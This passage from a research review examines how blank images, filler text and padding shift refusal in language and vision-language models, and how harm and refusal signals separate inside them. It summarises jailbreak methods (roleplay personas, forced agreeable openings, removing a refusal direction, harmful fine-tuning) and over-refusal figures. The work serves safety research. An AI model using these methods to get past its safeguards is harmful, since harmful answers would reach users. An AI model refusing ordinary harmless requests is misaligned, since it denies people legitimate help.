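| Meaningless filler, mostly with a non-neutral instruction (Kim and colleagues) | Open Llama and Qwen models | Harmful | Less refusal, with reversals as length grows |
| Unrelated book text (Fu and colleagues) | 15 models | Harmful, scored by whether the model fully complied | Little change in most; much more compliance in Gemini 3 Flash |
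| Longer reference text (Eliav) | Five models | Harmless questions with false premises | More declined answers overall, with some dips |
| Layout of the reference text (Eliav) | Four of the same models | Harmless questions with false premises | Opposite directions in different models |
| Wikipedia text around a short passage (Chen and colleagues) | 15 safety classifiers | Harmful and harmless | Far fewer harmful texts flagged; little average change for harmless ones |
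| Rewording at four lengths (Aithos) | Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Claude models | Harmful | No change, a steady trend or a peak in violations, depending on the model |
| Open-ended wording (Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues) | 16 open models | Harmless | More apparent refusal in several models; almost none in others |

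## Do harmless and harmful requests shift together? The blank-image experiment

The blank-image study by Zhang and colleagues measured refusal of both harmful and harmless requests in vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. These models convert a picture into tokens and process them together with the tokens of the request.

### Seventeen models and a white picture

The researchers ran 17 open models from nine families on their own hardware, with no outside filters. Five have an optional reasoning mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Running those five with the mode off and on gave 22 settings. The researchers tested each setting on the 1,319 harmless requests of OR-Bench-Hard-1K and the 655 harmful ones from its companion set.

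The models received every request in five forms: alone, with a plain white image, with one fixed photograph, with one of twenty everyday photographs, and with filler text and no image. The image followed the request in 19 settings and preceded it in three. An open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged which answers were refusals. Zhang and colleagues called a change clear when its 95% interval excluded zero.

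### Both kinds of request move the same way

The white image clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making 10 stricter and 7 looser. The shifts ran from −0.95 to +0.76, where a positive value means more refusal.

The researchers also compared the switches in each direction within each set, which doesn't require equal bell curves. The change was clear on both sets in 14 settings, and in all 14 the two sets moved in the same direction. If the directions were unrelated, this would be as unlikely as tossing 14 heads in a row. Several of the models are closely related, so the 14 results are not independent, but chance is still a poor explanation.

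The table shows four settings that behaved differently from one another.

| Setting | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Threshold shift | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% to 74.1% | 90.1% to 96.8% | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B Clean | 20.9% to 4.8% | 61.8% to 29.3% | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% to 4.2% | 48.2% to 23.8% | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 81.4% to 71.1% | 98.6% to 98.9% | −0.12 (not clear) | +0.43 |

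In Qwen3-VL-2B, the z-score rose by 0.90 for harmless requests (from −0.25 to 0.65) and by 0.56 for harmful ones (from 1.28 to 1.84). The threshold shift is the average of these increases, 0.73, and the fall in d' is their difference, 0.34. If the threshold had shifted by 0.73 with d' unchanged, the model would have refused about 68% of the harmless requests and 98% of the harmful ones. It refused 74% and 97%, so most of the change came from the threshold.

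The Clean version of LLaVA is the best example of a pure threshold shift. Both z-scores fell by about 0.85, so the model became much more lenient and its d' stayed the same.

Pixtral doesn't fit the threshold view. Its refusals of harmful requests halved, but its refusals of harmless requests rose slightly from 3.6%. A threshold shift large enough to explain the first change would have cut refusals of harmless requests to about 0.7%. Pixtral became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although it counts as one of the seven looser settings. Qwen3.8-27B became better at this, refusing fewer harmless requests and about as many harmful ones.

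Sensitivity (d') changed clearly in 11 of the 22 settings, falling in eight and rising in three. Some of these changes may come from curves of unequal width. Zhang and colleagues report that the threshold shift was larger than the change in d' in 16 settings. When both are measured as movements in z-scores, a fairer comparison, the threshold shift was larger in 19. Pixtral is the only exception among the 17 settings with a clear threshold shift.

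The sizes of these shifts are harder to interpret than their directions. OR-Bench-Hard-1K consists of risky-sounding requests, so a 34-point rise in refusals on it doesn't imply a similar rise for ordinary requests. For harmful requests, the judge recorded only whether a model refused, and nobody checked whether the other answers contained anything dangerous. The 32.5-point fall in the Clean LLaVA model's refusals is therefore an upper limit on the increase in harmful answers.

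### Photographs, picture size and filler text

The content of the picture made little difference in most settings. Across the 22 settings, shifts with the white image correlated at 0.97 with those for the single photograph and 0.93 with those for the twenty photographs. The average size of the shift was nearly the same, at 0.42 for the white image and 0.43 for each photograph test. One of the few exceptions was Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by +0.64 with the white image but only +0.12 with the twenty photographs.

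A second run varied the size and number of white images in 17 of the settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift. The images took up 194 to 4,160 tokens, depending on the model and the version. No variation reversed the direction of a setting's shift. A smaller image was available in 12 of the 15 settings, and in 11 of those 12 it produced at least 77% of the standard image's effect. More image tokens strengthened the effect in some models. For example, with reasoning off, MiMo-VL-7B shifted by −0.74 with the smallest image and −1.22 with the largest.

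Adding an image also makes the input longer, so the researchers tried neutral filler text with the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the filler did not reproduce the image's effect. It moved the threshold much less in nine and in the opposite direction in two. For example, the threshold for GLM-4.6V-Flash with reasoning on shifted by −0.56 with the image and +0.41 with the filler.

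In the other four settings, the filler had at least as large an effect as the image. Gemma-3-12B shifted by +0.65 with the image and +0.85 with the filler, so the added length alone could explain the image's effect. The same is true of both settings of InternVL3.5-8B and of MiMo-VL-7B with reasoning off.

The matched filler came before the request, but the image usually came after it, so the researchers also tested the filler after the request. In ten of the twelve settings that had a clear image effect and allowed a direct comparison, the image still moved the threshold clearly further than the filler did.

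The filler results also help interpret the padding studies. In the main run, filler text moved the threshold by at least 0.2 in 12 of the 22 settings. It became stricter in ten and looser in two. In all 12, refusals of harmless and harmful requests moved in the same direction. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, refusals of harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 29.6% and refusals of harmful ones from 76.9% to 90.7%. Padding can therefore shift refusals of both kinds of request, as the white image does, though d' also fell by 0.57 in Gemma-3-12B.

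With the same filler, Qwen3-VL-2B refused slightly more harmless requests (40.0% to 43.5%) and slightly fewer harmful ones (90.1% to 86.3%). This fits the pattern of lost sensitivity, although the changes are small. The matched filler never exceeded about 4,200 tokens, so the experiment did not test the effect of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Judge error and random variation are unlikely to explain the main result. A second judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed with the first on 95.3% of about 86,000 answers, and its labels gave nearly the same shifts, with a correlation of 0.99 across settings. All 16 shifts that were clear under both judges had the same direction under each. But both judges used the same instructions, so they could make the same mistake, such as misjudging a reply that discusses the white picture instead of the request. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the shift changed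 by at most 0.05 in 14 of 15 settings and by 0.08 in the other.

The study did not test general ability with the image attached, which is the usual way to check whether a model has broken down. But an image of a few hundred tokens produced most of the effect, and such a short addition seems unlikely to disrupt a model that routinely processes images.

### Earlier white-image results and a clue about direction

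Earlier studies had found each direction separately. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, gave several models 750 harmful requests with and without a blank image. Adding the image raised the share of harmful answers from 26% to 54% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 9% to 34% in MiniGPT-v2.

They also tested two hosted models, which Zhang and colleagues did not. Adding a blank image barely changed GPT-4V's rate of harmful answers, from 4.8% to 3.9%, but raised Gemini Pro Vision's from 0% to 23.3%. The 0% looks suspicious, because Gemini's text-only counterpart gave harmful answers to 7.5% of the requests. A filter or failed text-only calls might explain the zero. Both models are long out of date, so the effect of a blank image on current hosted systems is still unknown.

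*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger effect on a different set of harmful requests. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers 1.9% of the time with text alone and 56.9% of the time with a blank image. A version trained with extra safety data gave no unsafe answers with the blank image.

The extra data came from VLGuard, a collection of pictures paired with instructions and safe replies. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, found that VLGuard training can make a model too strict when a request includes a picture. After this training, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of a set of safe instructions without a picture and 42.2% with a white picture. InternVL2.5-8B refused 38.0% without a picture and 48.7% with a white one.

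These studies seem to conflict only because each tested one kind of request and their models were trained differently. The two LLaVA versions in the blank-image study show the role of training more clearly. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) made both in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, removing harmful examples from LLaVA's training data for the Clean version and adding VLGuard for the Mixed version. The white image made the Clean version looser (−0.85) and the Mixed version stricter (+0.48).

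Training on VLGuard could plausibly have made pictures a cue for refusal. The dataset contains 977 harmful images, each with a reply explaining the harm, and 1,023 safe images, each with one safe and one unsafe instruction. So about two thirds of its roughly 3,000 examples pair a picture with an unsafe request or harmful content. Ding and colleagues found that most of its replies to unsafe examples were simple refusals that began with an apology. When they replaced those replies with reasoned ones, the share of safe situations that Qwen2-VL-7B handled correctly rose from 64% to 91%. This resembles Kim and Kim's result with text, although Ding and colleagues did not report the white-image test for the reasoned replies.

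This is the best available support for a learned cue in the blank-image results, because training paired pictures with refusals in this case. But it rests on one pair of LLaVA models and two models from another study. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the other models became stricter or looser. Possible explanations include differences in training and in how readily a model already refuses.

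### Does refusal depend mainly on the text?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* that refusal in vision-language models depends primarily on the text, not the image. Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect, though the disagreement is smaller than that sounds.

Li and colleagues tested ten models with 472 harmful intents, combining three kinds of text with eight image conditions. The text was a harmful request, an unrelated safe request, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a white image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful image, and the harmful request written out as an image in three styles.

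The results suggest that text has an important effect on refusal. Five of the ten models refused harmful text requests more than 90% of the time, whatever the picture. Nine of the ten refused safe requests paired with a harmful picture less than 26% of the time. With the neutral instruction, every model refused pictures of harmful written text more often than pictures of harmful scenes. This suggests that models often react more to the words in a picture than to what it shows.

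Li and colleagues also looked for neurons (single values inside the network) that cause refusal. They replaced each candidate's value with its average on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. With harmful text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, and replacing them all lowered refusal of harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. With harmful pictures, they found at most nine, and replacing those changed refusal of harmful requests by only about one percentage point.

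The main weakness is the choice of requests. Li and colleagues kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, so refusal had little room to rise. They acknowledge that their conclusion applies to requests of this kind. They also report that any picture, even a white one, made Qwen3-VL-2B stricter.

Five models appear in both studies. The table compares how much a white image changed their refusal rates, in percentage points. For the two models with an optional reasoning mode, the table shows results with reasoning off.

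| Model | Harmful (Li and colleagues) | Harmful (Zhang and colleagues) | Ordinary safe requests (Li and colleagues) | Harmless requests that sound risky (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +10.0 | +6.7 | +9.2 | +34.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +1.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.3 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −3.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −1.1 | −5.8 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

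The two studies mostly agree on harmful requests. Testing only those requests can hide the white image's effect, most clearly with Qwen3-VL-8B. Its refusals of harmful requests rose by less than two points in both studies, because it already refused about 97% of them, while its refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 50.3% to 77.6%.

The measured effect on harmless requests depends on which requests are tested, as the column for ordinary safe requests shows. Li and colleagues chose the requests in this column because they are easy to answer, and most models refused few of them with or without the white image. Qwen3-VL-2B was an exception, with refusals rising from 6.1% to 15.3% when the image was added.

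The data from Zhang and colleagues support part of the conclusion they reject. In all 22 settings, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless text-only requests was larger than any change the white image made to either rate. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the gap was 50 points and the image's largest effect was 34. The text therefore mattered more than the image, though the image had a large effect in some models.

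### How the image reaches the decision

Zhang and colleagues then examined where in the model the white image has its effect. These models process tokens from left to right, so the internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. When the image comes after the request, it can't change the model's states at the request's tokens. It can affect only its own tokens, the template tokens before the answer, and the answer itself. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of the 19 settings with this order, so the shift doesn't require the model to process the request's tokens differently.

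To test whether later tokens pick up the effect from the image, the researchers kept the image tokens in the input but blocked all later tokens from attending to them. The table shows the refusal rates. The Qwen and Kimi results come from only 100 requests each.

| Model and requests | Text only | With image | With image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
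| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking moved refusal back towards the text-only level in every row, although the Kimi-VL result could be chance. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it reversed 27 of the 37 refusals that the image had caused, but only 3 of the 45 that occurred with or without the image, so blocking did not make the model answer everything.

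With attention to the image blocked, MiMo-VL refused more than it had with text alone. Nothing from the picture could reach the answer, so the extra refusals must have another cause. The unused image tokens still change the positions of the tokens after them, and blocking attention may have side effects. In the LLaVA models, the picture came before the request, so the block also stopped the request's tokens from drawing on it. For those two models, the test can't show whether the picture changed how the model processed the request or only how it reached its decision.

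The next test used a refusal signal that other researchers had identified in text models. The signal is read from the model's state at the last token before the answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how the signal related to refusal on text-only requests, then used that relationship to predict refusal when the image was attached. The table gives the changes for harmless requests, in percentage points.

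| Model | Observed change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| LLaVA Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

The signal accounted for 56% of the change in Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% in LLaVA Clean. In MiMo-VL, it predicted a change in the right direction but twice as large as the actual one. In these three models, the image had therefore changed the refusal signal before the answer began. The signal accounted for none of the change in Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed. In those two models, the image may affect a part of the internal state that this signal doesn't measure, or change refusal only once the answer has begun.

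The last test changed the model's internal state directly, using a method from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026). They had found that ordinary and jailbreak images shift a model's internal state in much the same direction, which suggests that this direction mostly reflects the presence of a picture. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 63 harmful requests that it refused as text. The model refused 16% of them with a picture attached, and 62% after they removed the picture's average effect on its internal state. Removing a random change of the same size instead left the rate at 16%.

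These figures come from searching the start of each answer for refusal phrases. When Yin and colleagues used a language model as the judge, the average gain across five models fell from 41 points to 8, largely because the judge already counted most of the original answers as refusals.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-VL-8B on 100 harmless requests. They measured the average change that the white image made at the last token before the answer. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. A change at a single token reproduced or removed about half of the image's effect, which is strong causal evidence, but only for one model and only for harmless requests. The model refused 97 of 100 harmful requests with and without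 the image, so the researchers could not usefully repeat the test on those.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, propose instead that pictures make a model represent harmful requests as safer than they are. They compared the average internal states for harmful and harmless text in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to find a direction from "unsafe" to "safe". Even blank images shifted the internal states for harmful requests towards "safe", and larger shifts went with more harmful answers.

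This could explain the looser models but not the ten stricter settings, unless pictures make requests look more dangerous to those models. It is also hard to distinguish from a change in refusal, because Zou and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the input. By that point, the requests a model recognizes as harmful are mostly the ones it is about to refuse, so a shift towards "safe" could just be a shift towards answering. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the white image changes the model's judgment of harm.

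## Does the model still register harm when its refusal changes?

The blank-image study did not establish whether the image changed how the model represented a request's harmfulness or only whether the model refused it. Refusal rates can't distinguish between these possibilities, but measuring separate signals for harm and refusal in the model's internal state might. Most tests of these signals use deliberate jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about padding and blank images.

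### Finding a direction and testing it

At each token and layer, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. To find a direction, researchers run the model on two groups of requests, such as harmful and harmless ones, and average the states in each group at a chosen token. They subtract the second group's average from the first's and scale the result to length 1, which gives the direction r. To read a state x along r, they multiply each number in x by its counterpart in r and add the products, which gives x · r. A high reading means the state resembles those of the first group.

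A direction can separate two groups without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, researchers change the state and watch the answer:

adding the direction: x′ = x + αr

removing the direction: x′ = x − (x · r)r

Here α sets the strength of the push. After removal, the reading along r is zero and the rest of the state is unchanged.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction at every layer and token largely stopped chat models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all plainly harmless ones, so the two groups differ in both harm and refusal, and the direction could represent either.

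Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) also found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed 11, each from refusals of a different kind of request, ranging from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them raised refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, with some producing moral objections and others terse confusion. Most refusal rates in the main results are above 90% for both kinds of request, which leaves little room for the rates to differ between directions.

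Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful requests, depending on the model. Removing one built from a single kind stopped between 0% and 74%, and usually less than 25%. Many directions can therefore push a model towards refusing, but a direction built from a single kind of refusal rarely accounts for most refusals. The common effect of adding these directions resembles a shift in the model's threshold for refusing, since refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests move the same way.

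### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying the model's mistakes, meaning harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. They averaged the model's hidden states for harmful requests it refused and, separately, for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average the mistakes were closer to, at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the answer.

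| Mistake | Closer group at the last request token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

States at the end of the request therefore tended to group by whether the request was harmful, while states at the end of the template tended to group by whether the model would refuse. Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to models' states made them refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test in which harm and refusal would produce different responses.

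In their reply inversion test, the prompt describes what the user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm now calls for an agreeable word. Zhao and colleagues report these results:

| Request | Usual answer | After changing the harm direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
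| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

One reader objected that "No" is an answer here, not a refusal. A model that refused would decline to answer the question, so the test might show that the refusal direction doesn't control refusal. The researchers replied that they meant refusal in a shallower sense. They said the direction makes the model produce words with a refusing meaning, and the context determines whether these form an apology or a plain "No". They agreed that it is an open question whether models also represent the broader idea of declining to answer.

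If the refusal direction simply favours the word "No", an unchanged "No" about the cake doesn't show that the model still judged the cake harmless, which weakens one half of the test. The other half is stronger evidence. Adding the harm direction leads to an apology in ordinary use and to "Certainly" in this test, and a direction that only promoted refusing words couldn't produce both.

The two directions come from different tokens, and the state at a token partly reflects the token itself. This difference may explain part of their low similarity.

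Evidence from fine-tuning depends less on comparing positions. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal stayed largely the same. A classifier built from this signal identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion against Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 identified 17.8%. At least in these cases, the model's state contained information about harm that its refusals did not reflect.

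### The role of the template tokens

Refusal partly depends on the template tokens before the answer, which are identical for every request. When Zhao and colleagues removed the marker that closes the user's turn, the model could stop refusing a request it otherwise refused, even though the request's wording was unchanged.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground* that safety decisions rely too heavily on information the model gathers at the template tokens. They also found that detaching the safety mechanism from these tokens could make models less vulnerable to jailbreaks.

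Template tokens evidently carry information about harm as well as about the decision to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply partway through an answer. The model's states at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text well, and much better than its states at the answer's own tokens did. This held in several model families, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss.

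In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tracked the harm signal from the request to the template. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, and placed both in four roleplay settings. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 41–99% to 0–10% across four models.

At each position, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, giving a difference δ with the roleplay and r without it. They then calculated (δ · r) / (r · r), which is 1 if the roleplay leaves the original contrast intact and 0 if none of it remains. The table gives the results for AdvBench requests in the later layers of three models.

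| Outcome under roleplay | Contrast left at the request | Contrast left where the answer starts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal disappeared | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Refusal remained | – | 0.26 to 0.30 |

This looks like a harm signal that is still present at the request but has little influence on the answer. However, the paired requests contain different words, so their states would differ at the request even if the model made no judgement of harm. The small contrast at the start of the answer is also partly to be expected when a model is about to answer both requests.

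For two of the three models, a short system prompt was also removed when the roleplay was added. The third, Gemma 2, had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, so removing the prompt probably doesn't explain the pattern.

Changing the states at the start of the answer changed behaviour, which is better evidence than the contrast alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the output of three attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, with their output from a prompt without the fictional scenario. Compliance with harmful requests held back for testing fell by 56 percentage points. A cruder edit, which reversed the scenario's average effect on the state, restored refusal but not the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It also raised refusal of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma 2.

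### When someone else begins the answer

Kwon, whose two-by-two test compared harm with alarming wording, mainly studied the effect of making a model continue from an agreeable opening. In four models with up to 3.8 billion parameters, this cut refusal rates on AdvBench requests from 63–100% to 5% or less. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 100% to 15%.

Kwon measured harm with a probe, a simple classifier that scores the model's state from 0 to 1, applied at the last token before the answer. The model computes that state before it reaches the forced opening, so the opening can't alter it. The unchanged score therefore follows from the design and is not a finding.

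The design does not guarantee a high score on the harmful requests that the models answered, but their average scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 across the four models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 0.98 for these requests and about 0.06 for harmless ones. A high score could partly mean that the model had been about to refuse. Three of the models refused nearly all of these harmful requests when left to begin their own answers, and the probe read the position where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

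SmolLM2 refused only 63% of the harmful requests without a forced opening, yet the probe's average score across all of them was 0.96. Since no score can exceed 1, the 37% it would have answered anyway must have averaged at least about 0.89. The probe was therefore detecting more than a coming refusal, but it may have been responding to AdvBench's style, since it averaged 0.97 on AdvBench requests and only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest.

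With a weaker opening, the harm score also helped predict the outcome. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Length and alarming words predicted the outcome no better than chance. This suggests that harm still affects refusal when the opening doesn't override it. But with only 70 requests, the margin of error is about 13 points, so 63% is barely distinguishable from chance. The 72% comes from the best layer tried, so it may be too high.

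Kwon then tested whether the harm signal could restore refusal. Adding the harm direction while the model processed the answer restored refusal of 48% of harmful requests, compared with 14% for random directions, and caused refusal of only 12% of harmless ones. When the direction was also added while the model processed the request, the model refused 58% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. A broader change, based on the full difference between the model's refusing and complying states, restored refusal of 74% of new requests. The harm signal can influence refusal, but the decision seems to involve more of the model's internal state.

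When Kwon stopped the early part of a base model's answer from attending to the forced opening, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other tokens left it at 64%. The base model had no safety training, so much of the opening's effect seems to come from the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. A model can stop refusing this way without reassessing the request.

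### Jailbreaks that lower the harm signal

Other jailbreaks change the prompt, so they can also change the harm signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) examined 25 kinds of jailbreak on four models, using 352 harmful requests. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly reduced the reading along a harm direction, which suggests that the models represented the requests as less harmful.

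Ball and colleagues took this reading at the template token that marks the end of the user's instruction, where readings may reflect refusal more than harm. To account for this, they repeated the analysis with a harm direction averaged over all the tokens. The reduction remained but was weaker in every model except MPT 7B, so refusal probably explains some, but not all, of the original effect.

The jailbreaks that lowered the harm reading most were also not the most successful. One persona jailbreak succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5 14B while lowering the reading comparatively little. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harm reading may be only one of several ways to get a model to comply.

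Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *HARC* by measuring harm at the last token of the request and refusal at the template. They compared three types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results on Qwen2.5 7B.

| Type of attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewording by another model | Suppressed | Active |
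| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result is consistent with a model that registers harm and answers anyway. The results for reworded requests are harder to interpret. Rewording can hide the harm or remove some of it, so a low harm reading might be accurate. The refusal signal was also active in jailbreaks that succeeded, which is odd. Either the signal was too weak to cause a refusal or it doesn't fully represent the decision to refuse.

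For the persona and reworded requests, the harm signal was strong again once the model began writing its harmful answer, but for the disguised ones it returned only partly. The signal can therefore be weak when the model reads a harmful request and become strong only after it has started to answer.

### Training the two signals to rise together

If a model registers harm without refusing, linking its harm and refusal signals should improve its refusals. Chua and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuning method that they also call HARC. Training penalizes the model when either signal falls below a set level on harmful requests or rises above zero on harmless ones. The same penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch harm that appears only there. Training also teaches explicit refusals and keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the originals.

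The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests. Attack success is the average over four jailbreaks, and the last two columns give refusal rates on harmless requests.

| Model and training | Attack success | XSTest | CoCoNot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0% | 10.9% | 7.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 27.5% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2% | 9.1% | 9.4% |
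| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% | 4.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models stricter with both harmful and harmless requests, while HARC reduced harmful compliance without a general rise in over-refusal. If every failed attack counts as a refusal and the harmless requests come from XSTest, Llama's sensitivity (d') rises from 1.4 to 1.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 3.1 with HARC. Qwen's rises from 1.0 to 1.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 3.1 with HARC. These values are rough because a failed attack isn't always a refusal, but the difference between the two methods is large.

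The comparison doesn't prove that linking the signals caused the gain. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, HARC also kept answers to harmless requests close to the originals, and that alone could have limited over-refusal.

HARC was weak against requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 29% of the time against Llama, down from 35%, and 34% of the time against Qwen, down from 42%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a harm signal in those requests for training to strengthen, which fits the proposed mechanism. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples was also enough to break the link.

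### What carries over to padding and blank images

These experiments make it likely that models hold some information about harm separately from the decision to refuse. The fine-tuning result and the harm half of the reply inversion test are the best support for this. However, some jailbreaks lower the harm signal, and the readings can depend on the style of the request, so the experiments don't establish that refusal is based on a single, stable judgement of harm.

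Like a forced opening, a blank image placed after the request can't alter what the model registered about harm by the end of the request. The threshold shifts seen with that order must therefore have arisen later. They could still have involved a change in how the model registers harm, because the template tokens after the image also carry harm information.

Padding before the request can change how the model processes every word that follows. Himelstein and colleagues found that padding tokens usually made the model's internal states for harmful and harmless prompts slightly less distinct, so some harm information may be lost. Hadeliya and colleagues used most of their models through a hosted service that gives no access to internal states, so the refusal shifts they found can't show whether the harm signal changed.

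Researchers could test this directly in an open model by finding the harm and refusal directions on plain requests, then measuring both with and without filler before the same requests. Each request would end in the same token in both versions, so the final token couldn't explain a change in the readings. If only the refusal reading changed, the filler would have changed the model's decision without changing how it registered harm. If both changed, restoring the original harm reading would show whether its loss had caused the change in refusal.

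## Are over-refusal and jailbreak susceptibility the same weakness?

Over-refusal makes a model look too strict and susceptibility to jailbreaks makes it look too lenient, yet many models have both faults. People who call them one weakness may mean any of three claims:

- A single movable threshold inside each model produces both errors.
- Models that make more of one error make fewer of the other.
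- Reliance on irrelevant features of a request causes both errors.

These claims lead to different predictions. If a threshold links the errors, reducing one should increase the other. If reliance on irrelevant features links them, models that make more of one error should tend to make more of the other, and better training could reduce both.

### What a moving threshold can explain

A threshold shift mostly affects requests that are already close to the threshold. In the bell-curve model, a shift of +0.4 adds 0.4 to the z-score of every refusal rate, but the change in percentage points depends on the starting rate.

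| Refusal rate before | z-score before | z-score after | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.05 | −1.65 | 5% |
| 30% | −0.52 | −0.12 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 66% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 2.45 | 99.3% |

The curve is tallest in the middle, so a set with a refusal rate near 50% has many more requests just short of the threshold than a set at 2%. The same shift can therefore cause dozens of new refusals on a set of borderline requests but go almost unnoticed in everyday use.

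Cui and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a system prompt telling it to be helpful and safe. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 62% to about 97%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 13% to about 68%. The second increase is larger in percentage points, but the z-scores of both refusal rates rose by about 1.6, so the prompt did little except move the model's threshold for refusing.

In the other direction, a shift of −0.4 would lower refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 95%. The share of harmful requests the model answers would then more than double, from 2% to 5%.

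A threshold shift can't make both errors worse at once, whereas a fall in sensitivity (d') can. If s is the threshold shift and g is the change in d', then

change in z for harmful requests = s + g/2

change in z for harmless requests = s − g/2

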